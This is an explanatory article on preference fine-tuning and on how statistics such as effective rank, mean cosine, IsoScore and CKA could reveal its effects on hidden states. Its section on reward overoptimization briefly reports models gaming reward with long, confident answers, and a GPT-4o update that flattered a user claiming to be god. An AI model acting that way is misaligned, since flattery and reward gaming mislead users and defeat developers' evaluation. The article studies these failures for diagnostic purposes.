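# Does preference fine-tuning leave detectable geometric signatures in model representations?

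## Preference fine-tuning, hidden states and three training failures

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. People or another model judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The method helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. It can also leave a model with less varied answers, weaker skills, or a habit of writing answers that score well without being helpful. Developers usually look for such damage in what the model writes, but they could also examine the vectors it computes internally for every piece of text. Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the vectors for many texts form a cloud, and anyone with the model's weights can measure its shape. It is an open question whether preference fine-tuning changes that shape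 in a recognizable way, and whether the change reveals anything about the damage.

### From a token to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first looks up a fixed vector for each token. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises those vectors. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a small network transforms each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called a "representation" or "activation". The vector for "is" starts out the same in every sentence, but by the last layer it also carries information about "capital" and "France".

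The unembedding matrix turns this vector into a prediction. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the last-layer hidden state $h$ with each row $w_v$, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

A token gets a high probability when its row lines up with $h$ better than the other rows do, so "Paris" should get the highest probability here. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the process repeats.

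*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures the last-layer hidden state of the last token because it draws on the whole context and directly sets the next-token distribution. A hidden state has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so every prediction has to pass through a lower-dimensional space. If the hidden states concentrate in a few directions, one would expect the predictions to become more alike as well.

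A change in the shape of the hidden states does not necessarily change the model's behaviour. If we stretch every last-layer hidden state tenfold along one axis and shrink every row of the unembedding matrix tenfold along the same axis, every probability in the formula stays the same, even though the cloud of hidden states may now be long and thin. Real training does not make changes that cancel so exactly, but the example shows that we can't infer behaviour from geometry without further evidence.

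### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and calendar trivia.

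Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains on example answers, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning comes next and works on whole answers, including negative examples, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Some pipelines then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model receives a reward only when its answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, is verifiably correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open training recipe, introduced this stage. Because RLVR uses no preferences, it is a useful comparison for preference fine-tuning.

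The sizes of these stages have changed a lot. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to learn preferences, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 RLVR prompts. Newer recipes are more complicated. DeepSeek R1 ends with a stage that mixes verifiable rewards and preference rewards, and several developers now train many specialist models and distil them into one. Such a model may have no single checkpoint "before preference training" to compare with the one after. Research on geometry therefore depends heavily on open families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose makers publish a checkpoint for each stage.

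### What the two main methods optimize

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

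With a lead of one point, an answer wins about 73% of the time. The language model, which this literature calls the policy $\pi$, then trains on the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, and averages it over answers the new model writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

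Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. How much variety depends on $\beta$. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

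so take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards one point apart. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty leaves room for almost total concentration on one answer, even when training works exactly as designed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns this formula around. It writes the reward in terms of the policy, puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model, and so does away with the separate reward model. Let $g(y)$ be the amount by which the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has raised the log-probability of an answer above the reference model's:

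$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

DPO trains the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Each training step gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Some developers therefore add a term that helps keep the preferred answer's probability up. RLHF scores new answers that the model generates during training, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

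Neither objective has a term for hidden states, so their geometry changes as a by-product of training the weights to change probabilities. The formulas alone do not determine the direction of that change.

### Mode collapse, forgetting and overoptimization

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's answers, most visible when it answers the same question many times. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told to avoid 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. But when asked to describe a target distribution instead of sampling from it, the model got the proportions nearly right. The model still had the information, which gives reason to doubt that collapsed answers come with collapsed hidden states.

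In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out that less variety is not always a loss, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. Real narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the fall in variety on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Findings of collapse also depend on how variety is measured. In a well-known example, language models answer "Write a metaphor involving time" with just two kinds of metaphor. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a baseline that makes almost anything look uniform.

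Forgetting is the loss of abilities or knowledge that the model had before a training stage. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, towards a reward for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translating from French and at reading comprehension. Benchmark averages can hide such losses because newly correct answers offset them. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and wrongly after it, then subtract the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, two models that guess at random on two-option questions would show 25% "forgetting". With this measure, they found low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning,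 less than the older literature suggests. They note that even the corrected count may include questions where the model still has the knowledge but the prompt no longer draws it out.

Reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. (Some authors reserve the term for an actual fall.) Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more useful, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users so heavily that it applauded one who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then trained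 a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. More preference data delays the fall, but the benefit grows slowly. In the idealized model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the useful amount of KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data adds only about 2.3 units.

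### Why anyone would measure geometry

Detecting any of the three failures through behavioural tests takes a lot of resources. Mode collapse requires many samples per prompt to detect. Forgetting requires broad benchmarks with known answers, since nobody knows in advance which fact the model will lose. Overoptimization takes the most resources to detect because it requires a better judge than the one used in training, and Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge because of the cost of human labels.

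A geometric statistic requires much less. Li and colleagues pass ordinary web text through a checkpoint, keep one hidden state per text, and compute how evenly these vectors spread over the available directions (effective rank and anisotropy are two such measures). This takes only forward passes, without labels, generated answers or a judge, so it could be done at every checkpoint. They also found that during pretraining such statistics rise and fall while the training loss decreases almost steadily, so geometry can carry information that the loss does not.

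Benchmark scores can also miss the effects of preference fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to SmolLM3-3B. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, was 4.84 before training and between 4.59 and 4.94 afterwards. Flat scores like these could mean that a method did nothing, or that gains and damage cancelled out. By contrast, a method called ORPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 6.33 to 2.12, a drop that is obvious without a rank statistic. Geometric measures would be useful when scores stay flat, or if they changed before scores dropped. Experiments have yet to establish that they give this early warning.

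Developers could instead use the KL divergence from the reference model, which they already monitor during training. Like a geometric statistic, it needs no labels, and it takes little compute. But equal KL values do not mean equal amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, for a similar amount of optimization. They add that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. Hidden states can too, so a geometric statistic may well have the same problem.

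### Detectable, specific, diagnostic

"Preference fine-tuning leaves a signature" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

The weakest claim is that the change is detectable, meaning that some statistic differs by more than noise between the checkpoints before and after preference training. To show this, researchers have to record hidden states on the same texts, at the same layer and token position, and check how much the statistic varies when they use a new sample of texts or repeat the training with another random seed. If they instead measure each checkpoint on its own answers, a model that writes repetitive text will show repetitive hidden states, and the statistic will only reflect the collapse already visible in the text.

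A change is specific to preference training if preference training causes it and other training does not. A before-and-after comparison cannot show this, because any further training moves the weights. The right control starts from the same checkpoint and runs for as many steps on the same prompts, for instance with SFT on the preferred answers alone. Behavioural research shows how easily a change can be attributed to the wrong training stage. Jang and colleagues found the sampling failure in a Mistral model whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of methods on different data. One lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and 4% at DPO, while the other lost 38% and 23%. Studying only one line would have led to the wrong conclusion about DPO. Model families also differ, and Sinha and colleagues conclude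 that claims about a method's internal effects hold only for the architecture and layer under study.

In practice, the most important claim is that the change is diagnostic, meaning that the statistic distinguishes failed runs from healthy ones. A correlation within a single run is poor evidence for this, because reward, KL divergence, variety and effective rank all drift during training, and any two drifting series tend to correlate. Better evidence comes from setting a threshold on some of a large set of healthy and failed runs, then testing it on the rest. The statistic should also identify failures better than KL divergence does. To give early warning, it must cross its threshold before the behaviour changes.

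A diagnostic can be useful without being specific to one cause, as a thermometer is even though many illnesses cause fever. A drop in rank that accompanied mode collapse after any kind of training would be useful in the same way. A change specific to preference fine-tuning is not necessarily a sign of failure, since it may only reflect the politer, tidier answers the developers wanted.

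## How anisotropy and effective rank are calculated

Researchers record each checkpoint's hidden states on the same set of texts, the measurement corpus, and stack those from one layer as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $H$. Studies differ in which tokens they use for the rows. Li and colleagues use only the last token of each text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, sample tokens from 12,000 prompts with fixed answers. They also measure prompt tokens and answer tokens separately, since training might change only one group.

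### From the matrix to its eigenvalues

The average of the rows is the mean hidden state $\mu$. Subtracting it from every row gives the centered matrix $\bar H$, from which we get the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar H^\top \bar H$$

Each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is the variance of one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two coordinates, which measures how they vary together. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions, and the cloud's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, together called the spectrum, are the variances along these directions.

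Suppose a toy model has four-dimensional hidden states and we give it eight texts. Two texts land at $(\pm4, 0, 0, 0)$, two at $(0, \pm2.83, 0, 0)$, two at $(0, 0, \pm2, 0)$ and two at $(0, 0, 0, \pm2)$. The mean is zero and the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Adding the same vector to all eight hidden states doesn't change the eigenvalues, because centering subtracts it again. Rotating the whole cloud doesn't change them either, so the spectrum contains no information about the cloud's position or orientation.

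Many programs instead calculate the singular values $s_i$ of $\bar H$, which are related to the eigenvalues by $\lambda_i = s_i^2/n$. The difference matters a lot, because an eigenvalue is a variance while a singular value is proportional to a standard deviation.

### Counting the directions in use

A real spectrum has thousands of entries, so researchers reduce it to a single number. Write $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for the share of the variance along direction $i$. In the toy model the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The three usual summaries are

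$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, all three measures equal $k$. Otherwise they differ, because they weight small eigenvalues differently. For the toy model, effective rank is about 3.36, participation ratio is $64/22 \approx 2.91$, and stable rank is $8/4 = 2$.

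Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy formula in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where they needed a version of matrix rank that varies smoothly. They proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Their interpretation builds on a 1960 theorem by L. L. Campbell and involves drawing directions at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the variance. A run of $R$ draws from the toy model has $4^R$ possible outcomes, but for large $R$ nearly all the probability falls on about $3.36^R$ of them.

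The participation ratio squares the shares, so directions with small shares contribute almost nothing. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank, which equals 5 for five equal eigenvalues and falls gradually towards 4 as one of them shrinks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that noise in the hidden states biases the ratio upwards and a small sample biases it downwards. Stable rank depends only on the largest share, so the spectra 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 0, 0 both have a stable rank of 2, although the second has no variance in two of its four directions.

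The gaps become much larger with thousands of directions. Li and colleagues report that the spectra of language-model activations have heavy tails that follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where the spectral exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast the variance falls off. The right-hand column of the table below shows the result of each formula for 4,096 eigenvalues with $\alpha = 1$ (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). The table also includes effective rank calculated from singular values and IsoScore, both discussed below.

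| Statistic | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4,096 eigenvalues, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.83 | 3,139 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.36 | 431 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 48 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 8.9 |
| IsoScore | 0.64 | 0.01 |

So "the number of directions in use" can be 9 or 3,139 for one and the same cloud.

Unlike effective rank, the exponent does not depend on the model's width $d$. With $\alpha = 1$, effective rank is 281 at width 2,048 and 431 at width 4,096. Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, divide effective rank by the width, but in this example that gives 0.14 and 0.11, so the two models still look different. The exponent, however, describes the whole spectrum with one slope, which means little if the spectrum does not follow a power law.

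All of these numbers measure how variance is spread across directions, not whether the model uses those directions. Li and colleagues deleted directions from the hidden states and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0% with all its directions, 96.6% without the ten largest, and 15.5% with only those ten. Participation ratio and stable rank depend mostly on the large directions, which the model could do without in this test. Effective rank gives more weight to the many smaller directions, but it still reflects only their variance.

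### RankMe and the two conventions

Many papers call effective rank "RankMe", after *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which studied image models that learn without labels. It is hard to tell during training whether such models are learning well, and their representations sometimes shrink into a few dimensions. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods and tested them on eleven image datasets. Choosing training settings by highest effective rank gave ImageNet accuracy that was, on average, less than half a percentage point below that from choosing them with labelled images. They found that high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. They also warned against comparing ranks across training methods, which is a problem for using RankMe to compare SFT with DPO.

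They also tried the spectral exponent as a selection rule. For one method, VICReg, choosing the learning rate by spectral exponent led to 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while choosing it by RankMe led to 59.7%. They found that the power-law assumption failed on these embeddings.

Garrido and colleagues normalize the singular values of the embedding matrix, so their shares are $s_i/\sum_j s_j$. Li and colleagues also call their statistic RankMe, but they normalize the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the toy model, using singular values raises the effective rank from about 3.36 to 3.83, because their ratio of 2 : 1.41 : 1 : 1 is flatter than the eigenvalues' 4 : 2 : 1 : 1. The singular-value version is always at least as high as the eigenvalue version. Both are legitimate because Roy and Vetterli's definition applies to any matrix. But the interpretation with random draws treats the normalized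 quantities as variances, which for hidden states are the eigenvalues.

The two versions can move in opposite directions. Suppose the hidden states start out spread equally over ten directions, and that after training one direction holds 60% of the variance and forty others hold 1% each. The eigenvalue version falls from 10 to 8.6, while the singular-value version rises from 10 to 34. Participation ratio falls from 10 to 2.7. Three papers that each calculated one of these measures correctly could describe the same run as a slight compression, a large expansion and a collapse. If two papers conflict over effective rank, a reader should compare their formulas before looking for an explanation in the training.

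### Mean cosine similarity and the cone

Anisotropy usually refers to something else. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Mean cosine similarity is the average over random pairs of hidden states:

$$\bar c = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[\frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}\right]$$

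When $\bar c$ is high, the hidden states all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Researchers say they form a narrow cone, though how real the cone is remains in dispute. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so $\bar c$ can be split into one contribution per coordinate. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) does this and finds that a few coordinates supply most of $\bar c$. For example, if one coordinate equals 30 in every hidden state and 999 others are random with variance 1, the mean cosine is about $900/1899 \approx 0.47$, and all of it comes from the constant coordinate.

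Schaeffer and colleagues use an identity that clarifies the meaning of the mean cosine, $\bar c$. When every vector is scaled to length 1, $\bar c$ equals the squared length of the average vector, apart from a small correction for pairing vectors with themselves. It therefore measures how much the vectors lie to one side of the origin, not how many directions they spread over.

A second worked example separates the two properties. Let $z$ be a random vector in 1,000 dimensions that spreads equally in all of them and has a mean squared length of 1. Two such vectors are almost perpendicular, so their mean cosine is about 0. Now add a fixed vector $m$ of length 3 to every one. The dot product of two shifted vectors is

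$$(m+z)\cdot(m+z') = \|m\|^2 + m\cdot z' + z\cdot m + z\cdot z' \approx 9$$

because the last three terms average to zero and are small in high dimensions. Each shifted vector has a squared length of about $9 + 1 = 10$. The mean cosine is therefore about 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, a narrow cone by any standard. Yet centering takes $m$ away again, and the effective rank is 1,000 both before and after the shift.

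Hidden states can also have low effective rank without forming a cone. If they all lie on a line through the origin, half on each side, the cosines between them are +1 and −1 and average to 0, while the effective rank is 1. Since either property can occur without the other, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

These calculations depend on centering. Without it, the mean in the shifted example counts as a single direction holding 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and effective rank calculated from eigenvalues drops from 1,000 to 2.8. Calculated from singular values, it drops only to about 737. Garrido and colleagues' formula includes no centering step, so anyone who copies it for language models may report a change in rank when only the mean has moved. Means can be very large in practice. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinates between −32 and 198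 in the mean vector of GPT-2's embeddings of Wikipedia text.

*The Shape of Learning* (2023) and *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) instead define anisotropy as the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance after centering, which is 1 divided by the stable rank. In the shifted example, anisotropy is 0.9 by the cosine definition and 0.001 by this one.

Real data show the same split. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about twelve topics from 15 language models and turned them into vectors with a separate embedding model. Within each model's answers, metaphors about time had the highest mean cosine of any topic, 0.854. After centering, they also had the second-highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio. Most of the answers compared time to a river, but the small differences among their vectors pointed in many directions. These vectors represent finished texts, not the hidden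 states of the models that wrote them, but the measures are calculated the same way for both.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned language models with a penalty on mean cosine similarity, which earlier researchers had proposed as a way to make representations more even. The penalty changed the mean of the hidden states but not how evenly their variance was spread. Preference training could instead push all hidden states in a shared direction, such as towards a polite register, which would raise mean cosine similarity without reducing effective rank.

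Rudman and Eickhoff also write that mean cosine is 0 for centered data, whatever the data's shape. This is only roughly true, because length affects the mean of the vectors but not their cosines. For example, nine vectors of length 1 pointing right and one of length 9 pointing left have a mean of zero, but their mean cosine over pairs is 0.6. A few very long hidden states can therefore leave a high mean cosine even after centering. Liu and colleagues report mean cosine before and after centering, so readers can at least see how much of it comes from the mean.

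### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues define isotropy strictly: a cloud is isotropic when its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so that every direction has the same variance. By that definition the mean is irrelevant, and mean cosine does not measure isotropy at all. They proposed IsoScore as a replacement. The calculation starts from the eigenvalues, written as a vector $\lambda$, and rescales them to length $\sqrt d$. It then measures their distance from a vector of ones, which is what a perfectly isotropic cloud would have:

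$$\delta = \frac{\big\|\sqrt d\,\lambda/\|\lambda\| - \mathbf 1\big\|}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}$$

The denominator makes $\delta$ run from 0 for a perfectly even cloud to 1 for a line. A last step converts $\delta$ into a score that rises in proportion to the number of equally used directions:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\big(d - \delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}$$

For the toy model, $\delta$ is about 0.54 and the score is 0.64. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, simplified the algebra for IsoScore*, a variant by Rudman and Eickhoff that stabilizes the covariance estimate. Their result also holds for the original score:

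$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}$$

With a participation ratio of 2.91 and $d = 4$, this gives 0.64 again. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so reporting both does not provide independent confirmation. They also share the same weaknesses. Bernas and colleagues stress that two clouds with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if their variance lies in entirely different directions. They also give an example where removing the two directions that hold 99% of the variance lowers the score, because the remaining variance is even more unevenly distributed.

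### Comparing two checkpoints

The statistics above each describe one model at a time. If a preference-tuned checkpoint has the same effective rank as its SFT predecessor, its hidden states may still have changed completely. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states directly. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centered matrices of two checkpoints, with the same texts in the same order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

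$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting, writes the same quantity in terms of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which list the dot products between every pair of texts. In this form the idea is easier to see: CKA is high when texts that are close together in one checkpoint are also close together in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

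CKA does not change if we move, rotate or uniformly rescale either cloud. The second worked example therefore has a CKA of 1 between the original and the shifted vectors, even though the mean cosine went from 0 to 0.9. CKA does change if we stretch a cloud along one axis, even if the next weight matrix cancels the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues accept this because a similarity score that did not change under any invertible linear map would be useless whenever the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. They prove that such a score would then give every full-rank pair the same value.

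Either CKA or effective rank can change substantially while the other stays nearly the same. If the toy model loses its two smallest directions and nothing else changes, effective rank falls from 3.36 to 1.89, but CKA between the old and new states is still 0.95. If training instead keeps the spectrum but changes the variances of the four pairs of texts from 4, 2, 1 and 1 to 1, 1, 2 and 4, every spectral statistic stays the same, while CKA drops to 0.55. A CKA close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the small directions remain, and a stable effective rank is no evidence that the model still arranges texts in the same way.

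### Hidden states and weights

Weight matrices also have singular values, so one can calculate their effective rank without running any text through the model. Papers often call this "effective rank" too, although it is a different measurement from the effective rank of hidden states. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, calculated it for the unembedding matrix and divided it by the largest possible value. They trained 108 small models with up to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, varying settings such as batch size and weight decay. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix changed a lot with these settings, while that of the last-layer hidden states hardly changed, and the two showed little correlation. These are small pretrained models, so the result may not carry over to preference training of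 large ones, but it shows that one measurement can't be used as a stand-in for the other.

Researchers also measure the change in the weights, $\Delta W$. Many of them fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns two thin matrices whose product is $\Delta W$. Liu and colleagues set the rank of that product to 16 in most of their runs. The update is then low-rank because the experimenter chose that limit, so its low rank is not a discovery about preferences. A low-rank update also doesn't make the hidden states low-rank, because the model still uses the original weights.

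To see whether two training stages change the same part of a weight matrix, Liu and colleagues take the $k$ leading left singular vectors of each update as the columns of matrices $Q_s$ and $Q_t$, and calculate

$$\Omega(s,t) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big\|Q_s^\top Q_t\big\|_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if both updates use the same $k$ directions and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions have an expected overlap of $16/2048$, or about 0.008, so even an overlap of 0.1 is more than ten times what we would expect by chance.

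## Why embeddings form a cone before preference training

High mean cosine similarity appeared in language models years before preference fine-tuning became common. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three models: ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT and GPT-2, which are Transformers, like nearly all current language models. If hidden states were spread evenly around the origin, random pairs of words would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. The average also tended to rise in the higher layers of BERT and ELMo, with some exceptions.

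Almost every layer was more anisotropic than the input layer, where vectors do not yet depend on context. Ethayarajh took this as a sign that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. Anisotropy also makes similarities hard to interpret. If two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95 but random words in the same layer average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than an average random pair, despite their high cosine. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average before interpreting any similarity.

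### How training pushes rare words together

"Embedding" can mean a hidden state, as in Ethayarajh's work, or a row of the matrix that stores one fixed vector per token. The best-known explanation of the cone concerns the rows. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that almost any two rows had a positive cosine similarity in a Transformer trained to translate between English and German. Word vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, spread around the origin in all directions.

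The translation model used weight tying, which means that one matrix both supplies the input vectors and serves as the unembedding matrix. Suppose the hidden state is $h$ and the correct next token is $v$. If we follow the gradient of the log-probability with step size $\eta$, the output rows change by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,\big(1-p(v)\big)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_u = -\eta\,p(u)\,h \quad \text{for every other token } u$$

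Each update moves the correct token's row towards the hidden state $h$ and all other rows away from it. Common words get many updates of both kinds. A rare word is almost never the correct token, so nearly all its updates push its row away from some hidden state. More than 90% of the words in the translation data had a frequency below one in ten thousand.

These pushes could largely cancel if the hidden states pointed in all directions, but not if they all lie on one side of the origin. Gao, He and colleagues call a direction "uniformly negative" if its dot product with every hidden state is negative. They prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, does not include the origin.

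For example, if there are three hidden states at $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, the direction $(-1,0)$ has a dot product of −1 with each of them. If a word never occurs in the training text, moving its row to $(-k,0)$ gives it a score of $-k$ in every context. A larger $k$ always lowers the loss, so training would keep pushing the row outward without limit. A fourth hidden state at $(-1,0)$ would put the origin inside the hull. The word's score in that context would then be $+k$, so increasing $k$ would eventually raise the loss and the row would stop moving outward.

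Gao, He and colleagues argue that layer normalization makes the one-sided case almost certain. It standardizes the coordinates of each hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. They add that any two rare words are absent from nearly the same set of sentences, so training pushes their embeddings in nearly the same way, and their best positions lie close together. Since most words in the vocabulary are rare, most embeddings end up in one narrow region.

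With weight tying, the input vectors are the same as the output rows, so they form the same cone. But the argument assumes that the hidden states already lie on one side of the origin, so it does not fully explain why the hidden states form a cone.

More recent evidence suggests that token frequency affects the rows, though not equally in all models. Bernas and colleagues followed each token's row through the later training checkpoints of Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of open models, and measured how far it moved from its average position. Rows of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log-frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, which learns by filling in masked words, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the masking or the balanced mix of languages in EuroBERT's training text weakened the effect.

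### A few coordinates carry most of the cosine

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributed to the mean cosine in four models with 768 coordinates each, using Wikipedia text. GPT-2's last layer had a mean cosine of 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%. In XLNet's last layer, the main outlier averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In these cases, the cone is mostly a large offset along one or a few axes.

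These coordinates also vary a lot from token to token. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones, so that coordinate had largely determined which tokens appeared similar. Centering removes an outlier coordinate's mean but not its variance, so the coordinate can also dominate the spectrum and lower the effective rank.

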